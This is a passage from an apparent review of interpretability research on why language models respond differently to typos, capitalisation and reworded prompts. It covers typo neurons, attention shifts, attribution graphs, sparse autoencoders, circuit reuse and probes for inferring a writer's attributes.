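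These results limit how much fragmentation alone can explain. Across four benchmarks, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B lost between 2 and 9 points when every word was split into single letters. Zhu and colleagues found losses of 11 to 17 points in models of similar size after misspelling only one word in ten. Their benchmarks required more reasoning, which gives an error more chances to matter, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But like the gap between 80% and 40% in Llama 2, they suggest that wrong letters probably do more harm than unusual token boundaries. In the savings question, the missing "e" in "intrest" would then matter more than any extra token, and the surrounding words leave little doubt about what the writer meant.

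### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for individual units involved in handling misspellings. They gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word being defined ("cygnet"). For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words. They also made a control version with the same number of tokens as the misspelled one, in which "young" was spelled correctly but split into the tokens "y" and "oung".

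They scored each neuron by its average activation at the altered words and just before the answer:

typo score = activation with typo − the larger of (activation with clean text, activation with split text)

Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on clean text, 0.6 on split text and 0.9 on misspelled text. Its score is 0.3 rather than 0.7, because 0.4 of the increase also occurs when a correctly spelled word is split into more pieces. The researchers labelled the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons".

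All three model families had many of these neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers and few in its late ones, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. Tsuji and colleagues interpret these positions using earlier research, according to which early layers join neighbouring pieces into words, middle layers draw on the wider context, and late layers convert the result back into tokens and remove noise. On this reading, a model can use nearby letters to repair a typo in either its early or late layers, while its middle layers do the part of the repair that depends on the rest of the sentence.

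Some direct evidence supports the role of the middle layers. When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a typo, more of its typo neurons lay between 20% and 40% of the way through the network than when it failed. The 9B and 27B versions had more typo neurons in the early layers when they failed, so a strong response to a typo does not always mean the model has repaired it.

The researchers then switched the typo neurons off by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives accuracy with clean definitions, followed by accuracy with one typo:

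| Model | Intact (%) | Random neurons off (%) | Typo neurons off (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 / 86 | 98 / 87 | 84 / 73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 / 95 | 98 / 94 | 96 / 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 94 | 99 / 93 | 83 / 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 / 92 | 98 / 92 | 86 / 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100 / 96 | 99 / 96 | 93 / 85 |

Typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but Tsuji and colleagues conclude that they probably also process grammar and word structure in general. If the neurons only repaired typos, switching them off should lower accuracy much more on misspelled definitions than on clean ones. Only three of the ten models tested, all of them Qwen models, showed this pattern. In the other seven, accuracy fell by at least as many points on clean definitions as on misspelled ones. Part of the drop on clean definitions comes from how the researchers chose them, since a score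 that starts at 100% can only fall. But switching off random neurons lowered most models' scores by only a point or two.

They measured how unevenly each attention head spread its attention at each position, on a scale from 0 if the head attends equally to every available token to 1 if it attends to only one. The heads that changed most in response to typos spread their attention more widely, which would make sense if the model was using more of the context to identify the word.

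The evidence for specialised typo heads is weak. When the researchers switched off the 1.5% of heads with the largest changes, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on clean definitions fell to 69%, but it fell to 35% when they switched off the same number of random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was about 10% in both cases. Switching off the typo heads did clearly more harm than switching off random ones only in Gemma 2 2B and the two smallest Qwen models. The researchers ran each experiment once, and a single random draw may include a head that the model can't do without. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a unit that repairs typos from one that typos disrupt. They judge that one "typo head" in Gemma 2 9B, which normally recognises sentence boundaries, was merely disrupted.

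### The trace that a typo leaves

A model can recover a word and still retain a sign that the text was misspelled. Lee and Lee looked for such a sign in the activation at the last token of a prompt, after the model had read the whole question. They chose the layer at which clean and misspelled prompts differed most clearly, using the score

separation = (distance between the two average activations)² / (spread of clean activations + spread of misspelled activations)

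A difference at this point might only mean that the model was about to answer wrongly, since it does so more often when questions are misspelled. To check this, Lee and Lee found the direction that separates clean questions the model answered wrongly from those it answered correctly. Misspelled questions also differed from clean ones in another direction, whether or not the model answered them correctly.

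They also trained a probe on three kinds of typo and tested it on a fourth, using questions from a different exam. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen misspelled prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four models averaged between 0.905 and 0.943. The hardest typo to detect was a missing final consonant, which always leaves a valid syllable, but the values were still between 0.84 and 0.92, so the probe wasn't just detecting stray letters.

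Like any probe result, this shows only an association, although Lee and Lee could still use it to decide when to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The inference explanation holds only if information about misspellings is still present when the model begins its answer, and in these four models it is.

### Capital letters and attention

The 13 models that Dillitzer and colleagues studied comprise seven text models that answer directly, two text models with a reasoning phase and four models that also accept images. For each text question, the researchers located the correct answer in the prompt and called it the target. Everything else was context. They then changed the case of the letters according to 15 schemes, in five groups of three:

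| Group | Target | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | capitals, lowercase or title case | same as target |
| Emphasis | capitals | lowercase, alternating or original |
| Title case | title case | capitals, lowercase or original |
| Alternating | aLtErNaTiNg | capitals, lowercase or original |
| De-emphasis | lowercase | capitals, alternating or original |

To measure attention, they stopped just before the model produced its first token. They averaged the final layer's attention weights over all heads, discarded the system prompt and special tokens, and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1. The target's share was the sum of the weights on its tokens. (The paper's main text describes an average over all layers, but the detailed protocol in its appendix specifies the final one.)

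On Qwen 2.5 7B, schemes that put the target in alternating case raised its share of attention by up to 2.77 percentage points, averaged over two multiple-choice benchmarks and one reading comprehension benchmark. Accuracy under these schemes fell by up to 2.88 points. Capitalising the target in a lowercase context raised its share of attention by 2.05 points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Capitalising the whole prompt raised the target's share by 1.16 points. Most schemes that used neither capitals nor alternating case on the target changed its share by less than 0.4 points.

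Llama 3.1 8B had both the largest gain in average accuracy, 8.95 points with a capitalised target, and the largest loss, 13.96 points with a target in alternating case. But alternating case raised Qwen 2.5 7B's success rate on a set of programming problems from 11.9% to as much as 15.1%.

The two text models with a reasoning phase showed almost no effect. The target's share of attention rose by at most 0.23 points, and accuracy usually changed by less than 0.5 points. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning filters out differences in case, but their figures support this only weakly. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, guessing would score about 10%, but gpt-oss-20B scored 0.33% and Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3.7%. Scores this low suggest that the evaluation failed to capture most of the models' answers, and they leave almost no room for accuracy to fall.

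Reasoning cannot explain the small change in attention either, because the researchers measured it before the model had generated any reasoning. The target's share of attention was also much smaller in these models to begin with. In relative terms, Qwen3-4B-Thinking responded about as strongly as Qwen 2.5 7B. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, alternating case raised the share from 0.006 to 0.010 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 0.061 to 0.104 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Among the models that accept images, those with a reasoning phase shifted the most attention from the image to the text.

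### Capitals as a hint

Capitalising the correct option in a multiple-choice question makes it stand out, so a model could score higher by favouring that option without understanding the question any better. Llama 3.1 8B answered 29.6% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly in ordinary case and 44.4% with the correct option in capitals and the rest in lowercase. With the rest in alternating case, which should make the question harder to read, it still scored 34.4%.

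Alternating case may make a model less likely to choose an option. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 72.7% to between 42% and 54% when the correct option was in alternating case. When everything except the correct option was in alternating case, accuracy rose slightly, to 74.4%. A tendency to choose normal-looking options would explain both results. If alternating case were only hard to read, accuracy should have fallen further in the second test, where the question and all the wrong options were altered.

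Qwen 2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern. It lost 6.8 points when everything but the answer was in alternating case, and at most 1.7 when only the answer was. Difficulty reading the text seems to matter more for this model. Small differences on this benchmark deserve little weight because it appears to have only about 117 questions, as implied by scores that move in steps of 0.85 points. Qwen's 0.86-point gain from a capitalised answer therefore comes from a single question.

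A direct test of whether capitals act as a hint would capitalise one wrong option and check whether the model chose it more often. None of the 15 schemes does this. Dillitzer and colleagues deliberately used the known answers to avoid misjudging which words were important. They present the result as a description of how models respond to case, not as a way to raise scores. That is a reasonable defence of the attention measurements, but it doesn't help to explain the changes in accuracy.

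They also asked Qwen 2.5 7B which word in a sentence had received its primary focus. Across 500 neutral sentences, it named the target word 12.6% of the time when the word was in ordinary case and 93.0% when only that word was in capitals. This shows that the model can identify the capitalised word, but it may not be reporting its own attention, because the odd word out is an obvious answer.

### More tokens, more attention

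The attention measure adds up the weights on all the target's tokens, so a word may gain attention simply by splitting into more tokens. If "running" is one token with a weight of 0.020 and "RuNnInG" is five tokens with a weight of 0.005 each, the word's total rises to 0.025, even though each piece receives less than the whole word did. The results are consistent with this concern. With lowercase context, an alternating-case target added nearly nine tokens to the average prompt, while a capitalised target added two or three, and the alternating-case target produced the larger gain in attention.

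Dillitzer and colleagues reply that attention doesn't rise in proportion to the number of tokens. An alternating-case target gained 2.44 points in capitalised context and 2.75 in lowercase context, even though the first scheme lengthened the prompt by 10.8% and the second by 4.4%. But the target is identical in both schemes and the additional tokens are in the context, so the comparison doesn't address the objection.

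They also found that the average shift in attention was positive for all three tokenizer families they compared, so a quirk of one tokenizer is an unlikely cause. Splitting could still explain the shift, because every tokenizer in the study cuts alternating-case words into more pieces. Gemma 2 provides somewhat better evidence against that explanation, because it keeps "RUNNING" whole and still responds in the same direction, although it does split some other capitalised words, such as "UNBELIEVABLY".

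The paper's strongest evidence comes from a subset of the 500 sentences in which changing the case left the number of tokens the same. Attention to the target still rose by 2.35 points with alternating case and 0.54 with capitals. The paper says that the tokens themselves were also unchanged, but that can't be true, because the model would then have received the same input. If the number of tokens really was constant in this subset, splitting can't fully explain the shift.

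### Does attention show what a model uses?

Even a real shift in attention may have no effect on the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found only a weak correlation between attention weights and other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, and often got nearly the same prediction, so the original weights were not obviously the reason for it.

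Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention might still be explanatory. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had searched for a separate alternative attention pattern for each input, which is weaker evidence than finding one model that works equally well with different attention across all inputs. They also proposed a simple diagnostic network to test whether an attention pattern is meaningful.

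*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if removing the components it identifies harms performance accordingly. A map showing strong attention to a capitalised word is plausible, but only an intervention can show that it is faithful.

One reason for the gap is that a head's output also depends on the vectors it mixes, called value vectors, which it computes from the tokens. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore define a token's contribution as

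contribution = attention weight × (length of value vector / length of output) × cosine of the angle between value vector and output

A token's contribution to an attention head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.8 and token B a weight of 0.2. If their value vectors point the same way but have lengths of 0.5 and 4, A adds 0.4 to the output and B adds 0.8, twice as much with a quarter of the attention. Cunningham and Cirone compared four measures of token importance in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by deleting the value vectors of the tokens each measure ranked as most or least important. Raw attention was the worst guide to which deletions would affect the model's predictions.

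Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention directly by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax. This raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions in GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no effect, a larger Llama model showed early signs of harm, and a fourth model had mixed results that roughly cancelled out. These are small models, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances but tested its effect over longer ones. The experiment still shows that moving attention towards a word doesn't necessarily change what the model does.

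Yang and colleagues blocked attention between the characters of a word and showed that it can matter. Their evidence comes from this intervention, not from the size of the attention weights. Dillitzer and colleagues changed only the text, so their experiment can't show whether the shift in attention caused the change in accuracy or just accompanied it. They leave causal mediation analysis to future work. Activation patching could test for causation by restoring the ordinary attention pattern while leaving the capitals in the prompt. If the gain in accuracy remained, the attention shift wouldn't be its cause.

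### Effects that need no inference about the writer

When a misspelling lowers a model's score on a question with a fixed answer, the model's failure to recover the intended word is enough to explain the drop. Models depend on this recovery, and it often fails. The effects of capitalising an answer option can also be explained without assuming that the model infers anything about the user. The capitals single out an option, whether as emphasis or as a hint, and give no particular information about the person asking.

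Writing entirely in lowercase, by contrast, has little effect on processing. In the seven text models without a reasoning phase, putting the whole prompt in lowercase changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro by at most 0.41 points. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it also barely changed the number of tokens or the attention on the target. If a lowercase request for medical advice gets a noticeably different answer, the reason is unlikely to be that words were split into more tokens.

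How models handle typos in ordinary requests remains an open question. These experiments mostly scored single words and multiple-choice answers, in models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the correct answer never depended on who was asking. If a model's activations show that it has recovered "interest" from "intrest" but it still tells the piggy-bank story, the cause must be something other than a failure to recognise the word.

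## Why can two prompts with the same meaning get different answers?

A model may answer one wording of a request worse than another even when both are spelled correctly and neither hints at who wrote it. In simple tasks, one cause is that some wordings evoke the requested task too weakly, so another continuation becomes more likely. A more general mathematical account explains why a model need not treat equivalent prompts alike, but it can't predict which wording will do better. Finding the cause for a particular pair of prompts takes finer-grained methods, which can easily produce a convincing but wrong explanation.

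### How strongly a prompt evokes the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) compares two ways of asking for the same thing. An instruction-based prompt describes the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), while an example-based prompt demonstrates it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). The study covers 17 simple tasks and 13 models, and its main results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. When that model was asked for the antonyms of the same set of words, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt.

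The researchers used the logit lens to see what individual attention heads contributed. This technique converts a vector from the middle of the network into logits, using the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end. For some heads, the vocabulary entries with the highest logits named the task instead of the answer. On prompts about capitals, head 25 in layer 16 gave "cities" and its variants, and on prompts about antonyms, other heads gave "opposite" and "reverse". The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten entries is on a list of words describing the task. It qualifies for a prompting style if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts, which is a lenient threshold.

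On average, 73% of a task's attention heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. A head can also serve several tasks. The head that had produced "cities" produced "companies" on questions about which company makes a product.

The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the heads did the same job in both styles. They averaged each head's output over many prompts, which kept information about the task but not about any particular answer. They then copied these averages into the model as it processed the prompt "Japan:", which specifies no task. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect. Patching the heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks other parts of the model must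 carry most of the information about what to do.

Prompts that got correct answers activated more of these task heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer. Adding examples to a prompt increased both the number of active heads and the length of their vectors, and in 14 of the 17 tasks, one or the other rose with accuracy. Replacing the heads' outputs in failing prompts with an amplified average from successful prompts fixed some of the failures. The task heads seem to work by directing a second group, the retrieval heads, whose top entries are possible answers such as "Tokyo". Amplifying the task heads led more of the retrieval heads to produce the correct answer.

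These repairs show that strengthening task heads is enough to change an answer, but weak heads may not have caused every failure that amplification fixed. Amplification can override a prompt. Moderately amplifying heads associated with Python made a model that was writing JavaScript switch to Python 90% of the time. Amplifying them too much made it just repeat the word "Python".

Some failures came from a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea could be either the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile or its country. Prompts with this ambiguous example activated the heads for naming a producer less and the heads for naming a country more. An ambiguous example changes the task, so it isn't a surface feature. The experiments with differently worded instructions come closer to testing a surface feature,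 but their tasks were ones that a single word can describe. Choosing between a formula and a piggy-bank story is a matter of style, and there may be no head that represents this choice in a form the logit lens can read.

### Why equivalent prompts don't converge

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the task. They treat everything above a given layer as a function that turns the vector h at that layer into the log-probability of a chosen next token. If two equivalent prompts produce the vectors h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point, gives

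log P(token | h₁) − log P(token | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient at h₀, which records how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in the vector changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so, to the same approximation,

|difference in log-probability| ≤ length of g × length of (h₁ − h₀)

If the gradient has length 0.05 and the two vectors are 40 apart, the bound is 2, so one prompt could make the token up to e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other. The real difference may be much smaller. If the gap between the vectors is nearly at right angles to the gradient, with a cosine of 0.1, the difference is 0.2 and the ratio is about 1.2.

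If a model moved equivalent prompts closer together, the bound would shrink towards zero and the answers would have to agree. Liu and Chu tested for this in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the bound still rose. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them.

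Part of this growth is expected, however. Liu and Chu evidently track the vector at the last position. Prompts that end in the same token start with nearly the same vector there, and the vectors can diverge only after attention has brought in information from the rest of the prompt. Vectors in the residual stream also tend to get longer as layers add to them, which increases the distance between them even if the angle stays the same. Two vectors 10 degrees apart are 1.7 units from each other if both have length 10, and 17 units if both have length 100. Liu and Chu rescaled all vectors to length 1 for the image classifier, but they can't have done so for the language model, because vectors of length 1 can't be 70 units apart. The two measurements therefore aren't comparable.

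They also tested whether the distance causes the difference in answers, by overwriting one prompt's vector with the other's at a chosen layer, which is activation patching under another name. For Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in log-probability was 2.49, equivalent to one prompt making the right answer 12 times as likely. The gap fell to 1.66 with overwriting a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. The shrinking gap shows that the effect of the wording gradually collects in that vector, but any model whose answers depend on wording would show something similar, whether or not it disperses prompts in an unusual way. Copying the vectors at every position would have removed the gap at any layer, so the remaining effect passed through the other positions.

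Two of their other results also need cautious interpretation. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound had greater measured sensitivity, but each family has only two or three members. In nearly all the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. But some templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a single letter, while others stop after the last option, so they make different next tokens likely.

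In most cases, keyboard errors moved the vector furthest, followed by stray spaces, punctuation and changes of case, and then synonyms. This agrees with the earlier evidence that damaged words do the most harm.

This account explains why equivalent prompts aren't guaranteed to get the same answer, but not which wording will work better or how the vectors differ. The difference could be a weaker representation of the task, a trace of the typos, an estimate of the writer's age, or all three. Researchers have to split the vector into parts to distinguish these possibilities.

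### Splitting an activation into sparse features

Individual neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, almost all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction d for each active feature:

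x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

(plus a constant). Training minimises

squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, a widely used autoencoder represents each residual-stream vector of 768 numbers using a set of 24,576 possible features.

An autoencoder's features never capture all of the activation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and found that the features left 6% of the variance unexplained in the first layer and 53% in a late one. The features' labels may also be wrong, because a language model usually writes them from the passages on which a feature is most active, and a label may misdescribe what those passages have in common.

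### Tracing features from prompt to answer

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to each other and to the answer on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding an activation, it predicts what the model's MLPs will output. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

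MLP output(ℓ) ≈ sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of D(k→ℓ) a(k)

where a(k) lists the strengths of the features at layer k, and the matrix D(k→ℓ) holds the directions in which they write to layer ℓ.

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a model built from features that people can try to interpret. The largest such replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's errors as separate terms and fix the attention weights at their original values. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt, although the replacement may still compute them differently.

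The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. Each edge has a weight:

edge weight = activation of the source × strength of its connection to the target

A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a logit directly adds 2 to that logit. Because the edges into a node add up, researchers can trace a logit back through the features to the words of the prompt. They then prune the graph and group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes but reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

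Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continued with "DAG". In the graph, each of the last three words of the name connected to features for saying that word's first letter, and those features connected to the answer. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened a later group that promotes "DA", as the graph predicted.

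The method fixes the attention weights, so the graph shows what information moved between words but not why a head attended to one word rather than another. This is a serious gap for studying capital letters, because their best-documented internal effect is a shift in attention. The method is easier to apply to other surface features, and anyone can make these graphs for popular open models with the library from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

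### Comparing the graphs of a minimal pair

Take the savings question with and without the single misspelling "intrest". An experimenter first needs one output measure for both prompts, such as the logit of "Compound" minus the logit of "Imagine", which in the earlier invented example was +3 with the standard spelling and −1 with the typo. The next step is to build a graph for each prompt and match the nodes, pairing each feature with the same feature at the corresponding word. If the typo adds a token, the experimenter has to line up the later positions by hand. The change in each node is then

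relative change = (activation with typo − activation without) / the larger of the two

which runs from −1 for a feature that disappears to +1 for one that appears. This is a simplified form of a measure by Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, who compared a model's graphs for one prompt before and after they altered a fact in its weights, for instance moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

Suppose a feature labelled "textbook definitions" has an activation of 4 without the typo and 1 with it, a relative change of −0.75. If its connection to the output measure is 0.5 in both graphs, its direct contribution falls from 2 to 0.5, which accounts for 1.5 of the 4-point change. Setting the feature back to 4 in the run with the typo would test whether the formula returns.

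The difficulty is that nearly all of the graph changes. Across 500 altered facts, newly appearing features made up 94.4% of it. Friedman and Song also measured changes on prompts about similar facts that they had not altered. When they kept only changes larger than 99% of these, the share of new features fell to 14.0%. For a minimal pair, the changes caused by harmless control edits can set this threshold. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses such edits as a baseline for changes in outputs.

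The comparison helped find features that promoted the new answer. Activating the top 5% of these features in the unaltered model raised that answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen only for their influence on that answer. For features that supported the old answer, the comparison was not clearly better than ranking by influence alone.

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a polite word, a random word such as "banana", or an insult to the end of benchmark questions. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 24.4% to 19.9% with polite words, 15.7% with random words and 15.6% with the worst insults. Adding "banana" leaves the other words intact and gives almost no information about the writer, so the drop doesn't require typos or a guess about the user. However, the models had to answer in a single token. When they could answer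 freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

The researchers then sorted the graphs' nodes by how much their activations varied with the added word. On one set of science questions, the worst insults raised the average influence of the most variable quarter of nodes by 70% and lowered that of the most stable quarter by 24%. The researchers suggest that the extra word draws computation away from stable reasoning. But they selected the variable nodes because those nodes respond to added words, so the selection itself accounts for some of this increase. The most active features were often detectors for the added word, such as "banana" or "please". Shimgekar and colleagues did not intervene on these features to test whether they caused the wrong answers, and they caution against reading the graphs as definitive causal explanations.

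### When the object was "the keys"

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They varied the names, the place, the sentence pattern and the object. The object shouldn't affect the answer, because it doesn't change who receives it. GPT-2 was right 79.7% of the time overall, but it failed on 42 of the 45 sentences where the object was "the keys" (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

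The researchers compared the activations of sparse features in layer 8 between failures and successes. They didn't build attribution graphs, so the comparison doesn't show how the features are connected. After correcting for 24,576 tests, they found 146 features that differed significantly. The strongest, number 17,491, had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic labels referred to cryptographic keys and encryption, which suggested that the word "keys" activates a cryptography feature and that this interferes with the model's choice of name.

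Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation in three ways. In one test, they removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every position. If the explanation were correct, this should have restored the right names, but accuracy on the sentences about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one sentence out of 45.

A simple classifier trained to predict failure reached an AUROC of 0.839 with this one feature and 0.927 with the top 100 features. With the 768 raw numbers in the residual stream, it reached 0.929. The features made the signal easier to name, but they contained nothing that the activations lacked.

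Finally, they repeated the study on five randomly generated sets of sentences. The failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one set. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because the second and third features in the original set were almost as strong as the first. Several features probably track the word "keys" about equally well, with small differences between samples deciding which one ranks first. This could also explain why removing one feature did nothing, since the others remained. But the cause might equally lie in an earlier layer, and feature 17,491 might be only a by-product.

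GPT-2 may have failed for a simpler reason than confusing John and Mary. Any first word other than the right name counted as a failure, and "gave the keys to" leads naturally to "the", as in "the keys to the car". The familiar phrase would then have competed with the intended task, much as naming a country competed with naming a producer for the Bluesmobile. Comparing the logits of "the" and the two names would show whether this happened. Patching activations between sentences that differ only in "the keys" and "the bag" would then show where in the network the two continuations diverge.

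### Whether the next pair would look the same

A correct explanation for one pair of prompts may not apply to another. Li and Subramani measured the extent of this problem in circuits, the small sets of model parts that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They studied six tasks, including addition and choosing between two names, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated the importance of every part and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these example circuits.

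A circuit is consistent if its parts recur from example to example. The measure is

reuse = parts shared by the example's circuit and the task's circuit / parts in the example's circuit

averaged over examples. If an example's circuit contains 200 neurons and 8 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 4%. A circuit is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would:

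specificity gap = loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits

The results depended on the size of the parts. When these were whole attention heads and MLPs, median reuse was 88.6%, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 points. When they were single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points and median reuse 3.9%. Sparse features might have combined the advantages of both, but in Gemma 2 2B, the one model where Li and Subramani tried them, they behaved much like neurons:

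| Parts of the circuit | Reuse across examples (%) | Specificity gap (% of normal accuracy) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heads and MLPs | 91 to 100, depending on the task | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4 on average | 29.7 |
| Sparse features | 17.3 on average | 28.3 |

The method for estimating importance also mattered. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits, or sets of heads and MLPs, with an overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

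These figures affect how to interpret the graphs of a single minimal pair. If the comparison singles out a whole MLP, that MLP will probably matter for unrelated requests too, so identifying it does little to explain why "intrest" changed this answer. If the comparison singles out a sparse feature, an intervention can show that the feature made the difference in this pair, but the feature may play no part when another user misspells "mortgage". To support a claim about misspellings in general, features must change in the same direction across many pairs, change less under control edits, and alter the answers to new prompts when an experimenter adjusts them.

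Some features do recur. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared graphs for five wordings of the same question and found significantly more shared features than chance would produce. In the experiment with added words, the same feature was often the most active one for insults in questions on different subjects. But the features that recur may not be those that determine the answer. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that most examples of the name task had in common, Gemma 2 2B still chose the right name every time. When they removed each example's own most important features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represented the sentence pattern, while the features that picked out the name varied between sentences. Misspelled requests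 might work the same way, in that a common feature responds to careless typing while different features determine how the model explains interest, mortgages or tax.

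## Do models hold an internal estimate of who is writing?

A language model's activations contain information about the writer, and a simple classifier can often extract it. The best-known experiment of this kind can't show that the model estimates who is writing, because a program that only counts words and letter sequences does about as well. Better evidence comes from classifiers that are trained on statements such as "I'm a woman" and then respond similarly to names and jobs that only imply gender.

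### What a text reveals about its author

The inference explanation requires that text carry information about its writer and that models can extract it. Even GPT-3.5, now an old model, could do this. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) gave it about 300 words from each of several hundred OkCupid dating profiles and had it choose the author's attributes from a short list. It was right about gender 86% of the time, ethnicity 82% and education 79%, compared with 50%, 60% and 56% for a baseline that used only the make-up of the population. It did little better than the baseline on age and much worse than the baseline on sexual orientation. In a separate check, leaving out profiles with gendered words lowered its accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%, so it mostly relied on subtler cues.

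Current models can often name the writer of a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts without web access or a list of candidates. It named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. This ability depends on having seen the person's writing in training. Claude Opus 5.5 did not name the writer of any of the 91 stories by unknown authors. Recognising a familiar writer is therefore different from estimating a stranger's age or schooling, which the inference explanation requires.

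In both studies the researchers asked the model about the author. Gwern argues in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* that such questions give only a lower bound on what the model has inferred, because it may be unable to put an inference into words, or nobody may think to ask for it. The essay proposes running many texts by one author through a sparse autoencoder and keeping the features that stay active whatever the topic, which would make up the model's estimate of the author. Researchers could then measure how much this estimate contributes to prediction by forcing the model to assume the wrong author and seeing how much worse it predicts the text. The essay reports no experimental results, and most researchers have used a simpler tool.

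### How a linear probe works

A linear probe reads an attribute from a single activation vector. To train one for gender, a researcher collects texts by men and women, runs them through the model and saves the vector x at a chosen layer and token position. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

P(woman | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

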